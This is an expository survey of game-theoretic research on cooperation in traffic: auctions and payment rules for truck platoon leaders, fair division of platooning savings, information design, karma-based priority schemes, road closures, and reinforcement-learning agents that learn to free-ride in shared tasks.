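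A designer could try to collect this money through the amounts that depend only on other drivers' reports. Sun and Yin check whether this is possible with a known test, which says the payments can balance only if the total benefit is a sum of terms that each leave out one driver's value.

Two drivers are enough to show the problem. Suppose each has a value of either 1 or 3. The driver with the lower value leads, so the total benefit is the higher of the two values. Each term in the sum depends on only one driver's value. If the payments always balanced, the total when both values are 1 plus the total when both are 3 would equal the sum of the totals for the two mixed cases, because both sums contain the same terms. But the first sum is 1 + 3 = 4 and the second is 3 + 3 = 6, so the payments cannot always balance. This argument does not assume individual rationality, so a designer could not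 avoid the problem by paying followers or letting some drivers end up worse off.

The theorem requires honesty to be each driver's best choice whatever the others' values are. A designer could require only that honesty be best on average, given what drivers believe about one another. Sun and Yin note that this weaker requirement allows more rules, but suspect that their auction has no equilibrium of that kind either.

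### Which property can a platoon give up?

The simplest way to get an honest report from the leader is to pay it an amount that does not depend on that report. Suppose the followers still pay 0.5 each, but the leader receives 3.75, which is three quarters of the second-lowest report. The leader then gains nothing by reporting 4.99. If it reported more than 5, it would have to follow at a price of 1.25 and would keep only 0.75. A follower can change its payment only by undercutting the leader and taking the lead, which is worth less to it than following.

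This rule is truthful, efficient and individually rational, but it pays out 3.75 and collects only 1.5. The deficit of 2.25 equals the most the leader could gain by lying in the original auction. A road authority might cover the deficit if platoons made better use of a busy motorway. Otherwise, the followers have to accept that a well-informed leader can take the same amount from them.

Charging each follower 1.25 would balance the budget and still give the leader 3.75. But the driver with a value of 5 could then report 2.01 and lower the price to about 0.5, saving 0.75. The other followers could do the same.

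Sun and Yin also consider excluding the driver with the second-lowest report after using that report to set the price. The drivers with values of 6 and 8 would pay 5/3 each, and the leader would receive 3.33. The platoon would lose the excluded driver's gain of 5 cents and some fuel savings. Sun and Yin describe this version as truthful, but the excluded driver seems to have a good reason to lie. If it reports 7 instead of 5, the driver with a value of 6 is excluded instead, the price becomes 2, and the driver who lied stays in the platoon with a benefit of 3.

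Another option is to announce a price in advance and ask each driver whether to follow at that price. Suppose two drivers value following at 2 and 5, and each would also save fuel worth 0.5. At a price of 6, neither wants to follow, so they drive separately. At 0.8, both want to follow, and if they draw lots, the driver who values following more has to lead half the time. Any price between 1 and 2.5 lets that driver follow while the other leads, but whoever sets the price would need to know the drivers' values.

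Sun and Yin prefer the original auction to the other options for practical use. Vehicles can run it by radio while driving and repeat it whenever one joins or leaves the platoon. When two platoons meet, only their leaders have to bid.

The auction does not account for companies that own several vehicles. Suppose the drivers with values of 2 and 5 work for the same company. The company could report 5.99 for the first and more than 6 for the second. The price would rise to about 1.5, and the two drivers outside the company would pay it about 3 in total instead of 1.

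### How should different trucks share the savings?

When trucks differ, the choice of leader also affects how much the platoon saves. The trucks then have to divide a total that depends on which of them take part. Bai and colleagues study this problem for diesel and electric trucks with different owners. They assume that the leader saves nothing and each follower saves 10% of its energy. Over 300 kilometres, following saves a diesel truck €21 and an electric truck €14.40. An electric truck should lead if there is one, because it gives up less by leading.

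With two electric and three diesel trucks, the total saving is 14.40 + 3 × 21 = €77.40. Splitting them into two platoons always reduces the saving, because a second truck then has to lead. For example, if one electric truck led one diesel truck and the other led two, the total would be €63.

A division of the saving is in the core if no group of trucks could get more by leaving and forming its own platoon. An even split of the €77.40 saving gives each of the five trucks €15.48. This split is not in the core, because one electric truck and the three diesel trucks would save €63 if they left together, more than the €61.92 they get under the split. The other electric truck adds only 77.40 − 63 = €14.40 to the total, so if it received more than that, the other four would do better without it.

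An even split is in the core when all the trucks are the same type. Five diesel trucks save €84 together, or €16.80 each. Four of them would save only €63 on their own, less than the €67.20 they get from the even split.

Under the Shapley value, each truck instead gets the amount it adds when trucks join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. A diesel truck adds €21 unless it comes first, which happens in one order out of five, so it gets 4/5 × 21 = €16.80. An electric truck adds nothing if it comes first (20% of orders). If only diesel trucks are there before it (30%), it takes over the lead and the diesel truck that was leading can follow, which adds €21. If the other electric truck is already there (50%), it adds €14.40. An electric truck therefore gets 0.3 × 21 + 0.5 × 14.40 = €13.50.

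| Division of €77.40 | Electric leader | Electric follower | Each diesel truck | Could a group gain by leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers keep their savings | €0 | €14.40 | €21.00 | No |
| Even split | €15.48 | €15.48 | €15.48 | Yes |
| Shapley value | €13.50 | €13.50 | €16.80 | No |
| Bai and colleagues' rule, with the highest stable payment to the leader | €14.40 | €11.72 | €17.09 | No |

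The first row shows a weakness of the core as a solution to the leader problem. A division that pays the leader nothing is still in the core, because a leader that left alone would save nothing either. No group gains by leaving the platoon under a core division, but the trucks can still disagree about who leads. The Shapley value removes that disagreement for trucks of the same type, because it pays them the same amount whatever their position in the platoon.

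Bai and colleagues prove that the Shapley value is in the core if a platoon has at least two electric trucks and the ratio of an electric truck's saving to a diesel truck's is at least as large as the share of diesel trucks in the platoon. In the example, the ratio is 14.40/21, or 0.69, and the diesel share is 0.60. With five diesel trucks instead of three, the share would be 0.71. Each electric truck would then get €14.70 under the Shapley value, and the other six trucks would be better off leaving it out.

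For such cases, they propose the rule in the last row of the table. Each follower gives up the same percentage of its saving, set as high as possible without giving any group a reason to leave. Among stable rules of this form, it comes closest to the Shapley value. Their theorem guarantees only that payments differ from the Shapley value by less than 100% on average, but in simulations of 12-truck platoons the average difference was 6%. The rule did better than two other stable ones, including one that pays the leader nothing, although the test measured fairness by the difference from the Shapley value, which the rule is designed to minimise.

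These results assume that everyone knows how much each truck saves. If trucks had to report their savings, a follower that pays a percentage of its savings could pay less by understating them. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that savings may be private and vary within each type, and leave both problems to future work.

Sun and Yin point out in their work on mixed platoons that a stable division may also not exist when the order of all the vehicles matters. They propose building such platoons in steps. Two neighbouring vehicles agree on their positions and a payment, then negotiate with others as a single vehicle. This needs no central computer, but good deals between pairs may not produce the best platoon overall.

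### Can competing companies form platoons?

Trucks have to leave at the same time before they can divide a saving, so some may have to wait. In *Game Theoretic Models for Profit-Sharing in Multi-fleet Platoons*, Johansson and Mårtensson (2019) simulate up to 29 trucks that want to leave the same place within half an hour. Each follower saves 105 Swedish kronor on a 200-kilometre trip, and the leader saves nothing. A truck can wait up to 10 minutes, at a cost of 10 kronor a minute.

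They compare several ways of dividing the saving. In one, the leader is chosen at random and the followers compensate it. In a platoon of three, each follower saves 105 kronor and pays the leader 35, so all three trucks end up with 70. The companies agree on standard figures for the saving so they don't have to reveal their own. A random choice without payments would also give each truck 70 kronor on average, but the truck chosen to lead would get nothing and might refuse.

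In a market version, some trucks set a price for leading and the others choose which one to follow. A third version replaces money with a score that rises when a truck leads and falls when it follows. For comparison, the researchers simulate trucks that all try to maximise the total benefit, as they might if they belonged to one company.

The trucks that maximised the total benefit did best, but those that evened out the saving came close. The score system did less well, partly because trucks that expected to lead had little reason to change their departure time. The market did poorly because followers spread among several leaders even when they could have joined the same platoon. Trucks that did not try to coordinate did worst.

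Even an equal split leaves some free-riding, because a truck that waits bears the whole cost of the delay. Suppose one truck would have to wait 6 minutes, at a cost of 60 kronor, to join another and save the pair 105 kronor. Together they would gain 45 kronor, but the waiting truck would leave alone because its half of the saving, 52.50 kronor, wouldn't cover its delay. The problem shrinks as platoons grow. A fifth truck that joins four others receives 84 of the 105 kronor it adds, so its own interest is closer to the group's.

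The other truck could solve the problem by paying part of the cost of waiting. *Incentive-based Platoon Formation* (Heinovski, Ergenç and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier proposals of this kind. One compensates trucks for catching up with a platoon or taking another route to meet it. The other pays leaders automatically, based on the estimated fuel savings plus a bonus, which gives drivers a reason to keep the lead but does not help them find partners.

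Johansson, Nekouei and colleagues simulated ten trucks with different destinations that shared the savings equally on each stretch they drove together. Trucks that pursued their own interests usually saved less fuel and drove alone more often than trucks that pursued the common good. But when all the trucks wanted to leave at nearly the same time, the self-interested ones saved more fuel. They were not necessarily better off overall, because the common goal also counted the cost of changing departure times.

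### Can better information persuade trucks to join?

Whether a platoon is worth a wait or a detour also depends on the road, since traffic or lane restrictions may make close following impossible on part of the route. An operator with roadside sensors may have better information about this than the trucks do. Li and Chen ask what the operator should tell the trucks if it wants as many as possible to join, which economists call an information design problem.

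In the paper's main example, four trucks could travel together for 100 kilometres, with a lottery deciding who leads. Followers are assumed to save 8% of their fuel and the leader 4%. If all four join and the whole road is suitable for platooning, the average saving is $2.31 per truck. Joining costs each truck about $1.50 in time and fuel, so it is worthwhile on average if at least 65% of the road is suitable.

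A simplified example shows how the operator can influence their choice. Suppose that 50%, 60% or 75% of the road is suitable, each on one day in three, and that joining costs every truck $1.50. If the operator says nothing, the trucks expect an average of 62% and stay out. If it announces the exact figure, they join only on the 75% days.

The operator can do better by announcing only whether the day is good, and counting both the 60% and the 75% days as good. The trucks know this rule, so when they hear that the day is good, they expect an average of 67.5%, which is worth $1.56. Joining is then the best choice for each truck if the others join too. They now form a platoon on two days in three instead of one in three.

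The operator has not lied, but it has left out information that would have kept the trucks away on the 60% days, when each loses an average of 11 cents. Over all three kinds of day, the trucks gain about 4 cents a day on average, compared with 8 cents if they always know the exact figure.

Li and Chen optimised this kind of two-message rule for two situations. In the first, trucks have different joining costs, which the operator cannot see. In the second, all trucks have the same joining cost, but each has its own imprecise estimate of the road conditions. The table shows the average share of trucks that join.

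| What differs between trucks | No announcement | Exact figure announced | Best two-message rule found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining costs | 0% | 5.15% | 8.74% |
| Estimates of road conditions | 0% | 39.27% | 51.83% |

When joining costs differed, the operator sent the favourable message only 18% of the time, and about half the trucks joined when they heard it. When estimates differed, it sent the message 53% of the time, and most trucks joined. In the second case, the average benefit per eligible truck was 7.6 cents, compared with 8.7 cents when the operator announced the exact figure. Compared with full information, the rule brought more trucks into platoons and saved more fuel, but left the trucks worse off on average.

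These gains depend on route length, road quality and how accurately the operator estimates the cost of joining. Li and Chen tried nine combinations of route length and road quality in each of the two situations. The median increase over no announcement was zero in one situation and 0.12 percentage points in the other. On 50-kilometre routes, the rules persuaded nobody to join because the saving was too small. On long routes with good conditions, almost all the trucks joined anyway. When joining costs were 10% higher than the operator had assumed, nobody joined in either situation until the operator redesigned the rule.

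Even when the rule worked as intended, about 30% of the trucks that joined were worse off in the first situation and about 26% in the second. Drivers who are repeatedly worse off may stop trusting the announcements, as in Brown and colleagues' model of route guidance.

Payments between the trucks, which Li and Chen's model does not include, could reduce some of these losses. In their main example, on a day when 67.5% of the road is suitable, the leader saves only $0.89 and each follower saves $1.78. Joining costs each truck $1.50, so the leader loses 61 cents and each follower gains 28 cents. If each of the three followers paid the leader 22 cents, all four trucks would end up about 6 cents ahead.

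Neither information nor payments of this kind can guarantee that a platoon forms. A truck that expects the others to stay out should stay out too, because otherwise it would pay the joining cost and find no partner. Everyone staying out is therefore an equilibrium after any announcement, and the figures in the table rest on the assumption that the trucks settle on the most favourable outcome. As in a stag hunt, the obstacle is the fear of joining alone rather than the temptation to free-ride. Li and Chen suggest guaranteeing a first partner or making commitments binding only once enough trucks have joined, but they have not tested either remedy.

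## Can cooperation on the road be sustained without money?

Haulage companies are used to paying one another for services, but many people object to paying for priority on a public road. The economist William Vickrey worked out the idea of congestion pricing in 1952, for the New York subway. Manhattan began to charge drivers only in January 2025, after rejected proposals, protests and lawsuits. The peak price was $9 instead of the $15 first proposed. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) use this history in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* to argue for karma, which drivers earn by yielding and spend on priority, but cannot buy or sell.

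### What is honest priority worth?

Suppose two vehicles meet at an intersection and one has to wait. Each vehicle's urgency is equally likely to be 1 or 10, and the vehicle that waits loses utility equal to its urgency.

| Urgencies | Chance | Average cost if a coin decides | Cost if the more urgent goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 10 | 50% | 5.5 | 1 |
| 10 and 10 | 25% | 10 | 10 |
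| Average | | 5.5 | 3.25 |

Honest priority cuts the average cost by 41%, and all of the saving comes from meetings in which only one vehicle is in a hurry. But if claims are free, both vehicles always claim 10, as at the intersection without charges. A coin toss then decides who goes first, and the average cost returns to 5.5.

Elokda and colleagues trace this problem to a theorem that Aanund Hylland published in 1980. The theorem covers a single decision with at least three possible outcomes and no payments. If a rule makes honesty each person's best choice and never picks an outcome that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off, it must amount to choosing a person at random and giving that person what they want most. A lottery for the right of way is such a rule. But drivers make such decisions many times, and karma uses this repetition by leaving a driver who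 uses karma to claim priority now with less of it for later claims.

### How karma makes a claim costly

Karma began in file-sharing networks as a way to stop people from downloading files without offering any. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) applied it to cars at intersections.

Every driver starts with the same number of points, say 10. When two drivers meet, each makes a sealed bid of no more than they have. The higher bidder goes first and gives up the points they bid, and a coin toss settles ties. Suppose A is in a hurry and bids 6, while B is not and bids 1. In one version, A's 6 points go directly to B, leaving A with 4 and B with 16. In another, they go into a pool that the operator shares equally among all drivers. If six drivers meet in three pairs and the winners give up 6, 3 and 3 points, each driver receives 2, leaving A with 6 and B with 12.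 The total number of points stays the same in both versions.

To see why B holds back, suppose 6 points are always enough to win a meeting. Spending them today, at an urgency of 1, saves B a cost of 1. Keeping them for the next urgent meeting saves a cost of 10, but B may have to wait for it and may care less about later costs. If B counts a cost at each meeting as 90% of the same cost one meeting earlier, and half of all meetings are urgent, saving the points is worth about 8.2. Spending them today would make sense only if B counted a cost at each meeting as less than about 18% of the same cost one meeting earlier.

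A simpler scheme would give each driver a fixed number of tokens, each good for one win. This worked in an earlier experiment with 20 tokens for 40 rounds, but its designers knew that people would be in a hurry half the time. With bids, the operator does not need to know how often drivers will be in a hurry, because the bid needed to win adjusts to how often they want priority.

### An equilibrium among strangers

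The example took the karma needed to win as given, but it depends on what everyone else bids. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) models a population so large that no single driver affects the overall pattern of bids. Each driver knows only their own urgency and karma, and meets a random stranger each time. Urgency changes from one meeting to the next with fixed probabilities that the driver cannot influence.

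For each possible bid b, a driver with urgency u faces an expected cost of

u × L(b) + α × F(b).

L(b) is the chance of having to wait, which falls as the bid rises. F(b) is the expected cost of all later meetings, which tends to rise with the bid because the driver keeps less karma. The discount factor α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next meeting relative to this one. Higher urgency puts more weight on L(b), so urgent drivers tend to bid more.

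In a stationary Nash equilibrium, the drivers' bids also keep the share of drivers at each level of urgency and karma constant, so a driver who has found the best way to bid does not have to change it.

Elokda and colleagues prove that at least one such equilibrium exists for any average amount of karma per driver. The proof requires the total amount of karma to stay constant and each driver's prospects to change smoothly with the behaviour of the population. They represent one round as a map from the current distribution of drivers and their ways of bidding to the next distribution and the best responses. A fixed-point theorem then shows that some combination maps to itself. Nobody has proved that there is only one equilibrium or that drivers who learn from experience will reach it.

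Bids in this equilibrium depend on a driver's points and future plans as well as on urgency. A driver with few points may bid nothing today to save for a trip to the airport tomorrow, and one with many points may bid on a trip that isn't urgent. Because bids aren't honest reports of urgency, karma isn't incentive compatible in the way the VCG mechanism is, but it only has to make the urgent driver outbid the other one most of the time. Threatening to punish liars would not work well, because a stranger cannot tell a false claim from a real emergency.

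### How far ahead do drivers have to look?

Elokda and colleagues simulated 200 drivers who each had 1,000 meetings. Urgency was usually 1 and occasionally 10, and drivers could often anticipate an urgent trip. The researchers compared karma with a coin toss, strict turn-taking, and an all-knowing dictator who always lets the more urgent driver pass.

When drivers cared enough about the future, both versions of karma were nearly as efficient as the dictator, even though nobody observed anyone's urgency. They were also much fairer than the dictator, both in how often each driver went first and in drivers' average costs.

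Drivers who care only about the present bid all their karma. If winners pay losers directly, almost all the karma ends up with one driver at a time, so the others bid zero and coin tosses settle their ties. Sharing the payments among all drivers prevents this, and it did better than direct payment at every discount factor tested. The difference was small for patient drivers, who save enough karma on their own.

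Censi and colleagues found that drivers need only a little patience for karma bidding to work well. In their simulation, a driver's urgency was 0 or 3 with equal odds. A driver with an urgency of 0 always bids nothing, since losing does no harm and may earn karma. When the discount factor, which measures patience, was 0.4 or more, the equilibrium was more efficient than a simple rule of bidding one point whenever urgent. At 0.85, its efficiency came closest to that of a central scheduler that knew every driver's urgency. The researchers are less sure of their results from 0.9 upwards, where the calculation may not have converged.

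Very patient drivers cause a different problem. When Elokda and colleagues gave the future the same weight as the present, drivers bid one point if urgent and nothing otherwise, however many points they had. Priority still went mostly to urgent drivers, but many had no points left when they needed one, and access became much less equal.

### Do people bid sensibly?

Real drivers don't calculate equilibria, so Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 400 people in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*. The participants were recruited online and divided into groups of 20. Each started with 9 karma points and played 50 rounds against anonymous partners. The winner of each round added their own urgency to their score. In half the groups, urgency was 1 or 5 with equal odds. In the others, it was 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Choosing winners by coin toss would give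 an average score of 75 in both cases, while always choosing the more urgent player would give 100 in the first and 112.5 in the second.

About 90% of the participants did better than they would have with random priority, and most of the rest had stopped taking part. The gains were smaller than in equilibrium, mainly because people bid too much when their urgency was low. Participants whose bids were on average within about one point of the equilibrium got nearly the full benefit, and those who were off by three or four points still gained.

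Some groups could choose only between two bids, and they did no worse than those with a free choice. A driver might therefore need only a button for urgent trips. The experiment is much simpler than real traffic, since everyone in a group had the same pattern of urgency and nobody could leave early to join another group.

Food banks in the United States use a similar system to distribute donations. They bid "shares" for the food they want, and the shares spent each day go back to all of them. Elokda and colleagues report that the system increased participation and made donations flow more freely. But food banks are a small group of known organisations, so their accounts are much easier to keep than those of all the drivers in a city.

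### A fast lane for urgent mornings

Karma can ration a lane as well as a single crossing. *CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) simulates 9,000 commuters who pass the same bottleneck every morning and all want to arrive at the same time. The road carries 60 cars a minute, 12 of them in a fast lane that the operator keeps free of queues. Commuters choose when to leave and how much karma to bid. The highest bidders for each 15-minute interval use the fast lane and give up their bids, which the operator shares equally among all commuters at the end of the day. Delay matters six times as much to a commuter on one day in five as on the other four.

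Compared with no policy, the scheme cut average queuing time by about 20% and travel cost by about 30%. Travel cost includes queuing and arriving early or late, weighted by the day's urgency. An optimal toll on the fast lane achieved almost the same reductions, but an operator would need to know commuters' preferences to set it, whereas their bids set the karma price.

The 20% cut in queuing is little evidence for karma in particular, because any rule that keeps the fast lane full but moving takes a fifth of the commuters out of the queue. The model's formulas imply that a lottery for the lane would cut queuing by the same amount but lower travel cost by only 10%. The other 20 percentage points of karma's reduction in travel cost come from giving the lane to people on their urgent days.

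Karma and the toll differed more in who benefited. In a second simulation, a wealthy fifth of the commuters always valued their time six times as highly as the rest. Under the toll, they took the entire fast lane, and everyone else queued for about 37 minutes, as they would have without any policy. Under karma, both groups queued equally long, and their travel costs were the same relative to how much they valued time. The researchers prove that an equilibrium with this equality exists and that, if everyone wants to arrive at the same time, every group does better with karma than with no policy.

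The comparison leaves out what happens to the toll revenue. As with the two roads, refunding it in equal shares could leave poorer commuters better off financially, though they would still be the ones waiting in the queue.

A modified scheme, CARMA+, gives up to four times as much karma to people who travel at the beginning or end of the rush hour. It reduced queuing by a further 36% and travel cost by a further 16% compared with the toll. However, the toll affected only the fast lane, while CARMA+ also rewarded people in the slow lane for avoiding the peak. An operator could offer that reward in cash too, so the result is not evidence that karma is inherently better than money.

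### Sharing priority in traffic without lanes

Automated vehicles might one day drive without lanes, using the full width of the road and agreeing on how to pass one another. Chavoshi, Ferrara and Kouvelas (2024), in *Introducing Fairness in Lane-Free Traffic*, use karma to decide which vehicles should change speed the most.

Vehicles that could collide within four seconds form a group, and each bids karma for a share of the priority. A vehicle that bids half of the group's total gets half of the priority. The bids go into a pool that the group divides equally. A shared controller then plans the group's movements, giving more weight to keeping a vehicle at its preferred speed the more priority it has. Vehicles furthest from their preferred speeds count as urgent.

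In simulations with ten vehicles, half wanted to drive at 80 km/h and half at 100 km/h. Karma was 98% as efficient as a dictator who gave priority only to urgent vehicles, and 99% as efficient in denser traffic. Equal shares scored 75% and 67%. Karma distributed access more equally than the dictator did, but less equally than equal shares. These scores measure who received priority, not whether the vehicles then travelled closer to their preferred speeds.

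No vehicles collided, and the controller enforces a minimum distance of 3 metres even when a vehicle bids falsely. But the controller has to update its plans every 0.05 seconds, and the calculations took an average of about 39 seconds in light traffic and 107 in dense traffic. Chavoshi and colleagues also do not settle how a defective vehicle could affect the karma system.

### Who could exploit or lose from karma?

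#### Drivers who leave soon

A tourist who crosses the city once has no use for leftover karma and may as well bid all of it at the first intersection. A driver who knows that one more meeting will follow has a reason to save. If urgency is equally likely to be 1 or 10, a driver who isn't in a hurry gains 1 by spending enough points to win now, but 5.5 on average by saving them to win the next meeting.

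Elokda and colleagues simulated a population in which half the drivers had a discount factor of 0.7 and half had one of 0.99. If the factor is the chance that a driver takes part in another meeting, the first group expects about three meetings and the second about 100. The second group, which was more patient, built up more karma and went first somewhat more often. A small tax on karma, with the proceeds shared equally, removed most of this advantage. It took 0.5 points from a driver with 10 and 8 points from a driver with 40.

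#### Extra identities

In the simulations, each driver has one account. But if every new account comes with 10 points, a driver could open another whenever the first runs out. Sharing payments equally among accounts makes this worse, because a driver with five accounts would collect five shares. The operator could start newcomers at zero, but then honest newcomers would have to yield before they could outbid anyone. Linking accounts to registered vehicles would make extra accounts expensive, though not for a taxi company that already has hundreds of cars.

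#### Hoarding

Karma can build up with people who never need to spend it. In one CARMA simulation, 2% of the commuters wanted to arrive before the rush hour. They never had to bid, but they kept receiving a share of the karma that others spent and eventually held almost all of it. Limiting each commuter to 30 points, three times the average, solved this problem with hardly any effect on traffic. The early commuters still get nothing for keeping out of the rush hour, though. They would benefit if they could sell their points, but wealthy drivers could then buy priority again.

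#### Different needs

Karma gives everyone similar access, even if some people need it more. Elokda and colleagues tested this by making 10% of the drivers urgent half the time and the others a tenth of the time. The frequently urgent drivers won 43.6% of their meetings and the others won 50.7%. A central controller that knew every driver's urgency would have let the first group win 68%. Karma worked as it should if these drivers were exaggerating, but if they were nurses on call, it did not meet their needs and the operator would have to give them extra points.

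Elokda and colleagues (2025) defend this equality by proving that, under certain conditions, karma equilibria maximise long-run Nash welfare, which is the product of people's average benefits rather than their sum. Multiplying all of one person's benefits by ten makes the product ten times as large for every possible allocation, so the best allocation stays the same. The operator therefore does not have to decide whose emergency matters more, but it also cannot favour the driver with the greater need.

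#### The ledger

Somebody has to record how many points each driver has. Censi and colleagues suggest that if winners give points directly to losers, a blockchain (a shared record that no single party controls) could replace a central operator. Dividing the winners' points among all drivers works better for impatient drivers but requires some central bookkeeping.

Even with an accurate ledger, it can be hard to prove that users have no reason to cheat. *Credit Fairness* (2026) discusses a different system, also called Karma, for people who contribute to and draw on a shared pool of resources. Nobody has yet settled, for the general case, whether its users can gain by misreporting how much they need.

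### Closing a road instead

Closing a road requires no accounts, and it removes the option to defect instead of penalizing it. This can help because of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's trip take longer.

Suppose 100 drivers can choose between two routes, each made up of a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes 0.4 minutes for every driver on it. The drivers split evenly, and the trip takes 45 + 20 = 65 minutes. Then the city opens a one-minute shortcut that connects the two narrow roads. The first driver to use it needs only about 41 minutes, so others follow until all 100 are on both narrow roads and the trip takes 40 + 1 + 40 = 81 minutes. No driver can save time by going back to a wide road, because that trip would take 85 minutes, but closing the shortcut would save everyone 16 minutes.

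*RAISE the Bar* (Oesterle, Grams et al., 2024) compared such closures with tolls that rise and fall with congestion. The simulated drivers ranged from those who did not care about tolls to those who cared very much. On a randomly generated network with 59 junctions, closing one road and charging tolls each cut average travel time by about 3%.

With the closure, travel time did not depend on how much drivers cared about money. With tolls, the drivers who cared most took about 3.7 time steps longer than those who didn't care at all, on trips averaging roughly 17 steps. On a second family of networks, designed to produce the paradox, closures outperformed tolls by a few percentage points. A congestion-based toll can't charge for a shortcut that doesn't get congested, so it has to deter drivers by charging on the roads leading to the shortcut.

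The researchers had searched for a random network on which closing a road would help, and they already knew the best closures for the others, so their results don't show how often a real city would benefit. Finding the right road to close is also hard. Oesterle and colleagues cite a proof that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can guarantee even a reasonably good choice on large networks. The best choice can also change with traffic. In one of their examples, closing one road shortens one group's trip from 17 steps to 15 but lengthens another group's from 25 to 26.

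In the earlier example with two roads and 100 drivers, the city would have to close road B to a different half of the drivers each day to bring the average travel time down to 45 minutes. Closing a road to everyone would not help, because all 100 drivers would take the other one and need 60 minutes. Some Chinese cities use number plates to restrict which cars can drive each day, and the CARMA study notes that wealthy people responded by buying additional cars.

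Closures also affect drivers regardless of how urgent their trips are. A driver who is late for surgery has to take the same detour as everyone else. If the city grants exemptions for urgent trips, it again has to find out who is telling the truth.

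## Do learning agents take up free-riding by themselves?

A vehicle that learns from experience may start to free-ride without anyone programming it to. In reinforcement learning, an agent gradually does more of what has brought it a higher reward. If letting others do the work brings more reward than helping, the agent can learn to free-ride by trial and error.

### Learning to fight over apples

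In the ten-agent game, each agent cooperates or defects in a single move. On a road or in a warehouse, cooperating takes many moves, and no single move determines whether an agent is cooperating. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore classified whole policies as cooperative or defecting, where a policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A game played over time is a sequential social dilemma if choosing between a cooperative and a defecting policy gives the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or stag hunt.

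In the game Gathering, two agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect, and the apples grow back after a while. The agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for some time. Firing earns no points, but an attacker has the apples to itself while its rival is gone. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce and less where they were plentiful. They also fired more when the rival's removal lasted longer.

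In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt prey, and both receive a reward if they are close to it when it is caught. They hunted together more as the reward for a joint capture rose. The same learning method led to conflict or cooperation, depending on what the game rewarded.

### Why one partner stops working

The agents in Gathering compete for apples, so conflict between them is perhaps unsurprising. Qu and colleagues studied agents that share a reward and still leave the work to a partner. In one of their examples, two agents face a task that needs only one of them. Both receive 1 if at least one works, but each agent that works loses 0.4.

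| | Partner works | Partner idles |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works | 0.6 each | Agent 0.6, partner 1 |
| Agent idles | Agent 1, partner 0.6 | 0 each |

Unlike in the ten-agent game, idling is not a dominant strategy here, because an agent whose partner idles does better by working. But once one agent works and the other idles, neither has a reason to change. Stopping would lower the worker's payoff from 0.6 to 0, and helping would lower the idler's from 1 to 0.6. Qu and colleagues measure the degree of free-riding as the difference between the agents' costs, which is 0.4 here.

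This arrangement gives the pair 1.6 in total, compared with 1.2 if both work, because the second worker adds nothing. But the idler has learned a policy that is only good alongside a worker, so rewards can fall when agents change partners. Suppose many pairs have trained separately, and each has ended up with one worker and one idler. If the agents then pair up at random, a quarter of the new pairs have two idlers and get nothing, a quarter have two workers and get 1.2, and half still get 1.6. The average falls from 1.6 to 1.1.

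### Making agents wary of their partners

Qu and colleagues' remedy is strategic risk aversion, which makes an agent pessimistic about what its partner will do. The agent judges a strategy x by imagining an adversary in its partner's place. The adversary chooses the behaviour p that hurts the agent most, but pays a penalty for straying from the partner's actual behaviour q. The value of the strategy is the minimum, over all p, of

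U(x, p) + (1/τ) × KL(p, q).

U is the agent's average payoff, and KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. τ sets how risk-averse the agent is. When τ is close to zero, the penalty is so large that the adversary has to copy the partner, and the agent maximises its average payoff. As τ grows, the agent prepares for worse behaviour.

Suppose the partner in the example works 95% of the time. Idling then brings 0.95 on average, while working brings 0.6 every time. With τ = 1, the formula gives idling a value of 0.92, so the agent still idles. With τ = 10, the value falls to 0.30, below the 0.6 from working, so the agent works.

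Their theorem covers games with two players who have the same actions, costs and rewards. For any gap δ, the players' costs differ by at most δ in every equilibrium once their risk aversion τ exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the game and on how randomly the players act. Halving δ therefore quadruples this threshold.

The proof compares each player's pessimistic value with the value in the worst case. The two get closer as τ rises, so the partner's actual behaviour matters less, and both players move towards the strategy that is best in the worst case. Because the game is symmetric, that strategy and its cost are the same for both. The proof also requires each player to choose every action sometimes, because the adversary can only consider actions that the real partner sometimes takes.

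Risk aversion makes an agent work when its own effort is worth more if its partner does less, but it does not always do so. If the task needed both agents, a worker with an idle partner would lose 0.4, so two agents that feared the worst would both idle. Risk aversion would not help the ten agents either, because each does better by defecting whatever the others do.

The two robots that push an object together are such a case. A moderate degree of risk aversion raises each robot's average share of the necessary force from one third to two fifths, which is best for the pair. If the robots are even more risk-averse, they push harder than the result is worth.

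### Do trained agents behave this way?

Qu and colleagues built the idea into a training method called SRPO. Each agent practises with an adversary that tries to lower the agent's reward while staying close to the real partner's policy. They compared SRPO with independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a widely used method in which each agent improves its own policy and treats the others as part of its surroundings. Agents had the same amount of practice under both methods.

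The clearest test of free-riding was a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two agents carry onions to a pot on a five-by-five grid. Both receive 1 point when either picks up an onion and 10 when either delivers one, but each loses 0.2 for its own moves and 2 for a collision. The researchers trained agents 30 times with each method and paired them with partners from other runs.

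Under IPPO, one agent always ended up avoiding movement while its partner did the work. How well new pairs did depended on whether they included a worker, much as in the example with random pairs. Under SRPO, both agents worked. They scored higher in training than the IPPO agents, and their scores stayed about the same with new partners. Free-riding persisted at low values of τ and disappeared at higher ones.

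The idle agent probably did not work because its partner would have collected most of the onions anyway, and a second worker risked collisions. The work itself was profitable, since an onion brings each agent 11 points in total and ten moves lose only 2. SRPO pairs scored higher, which suggests that IPPO had converged on a poor arrangement that neither agent could improve by slightly changing its own behaviour.

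Agents can learn to hang back even when effort carries no penalty. In the game Tag, two chasers receive the same reward whenever either catches a runner, yet IPPO produced policies that looked like free-riding. One plausible reason, which requires no selfish motive, is that a chaser receives the reward whether or not it helped, so trial and error gives it little information about the value of its own actions. SRPO did slightly worse than IPPO with familiar partners but held up much better with new partners and against a new runner.

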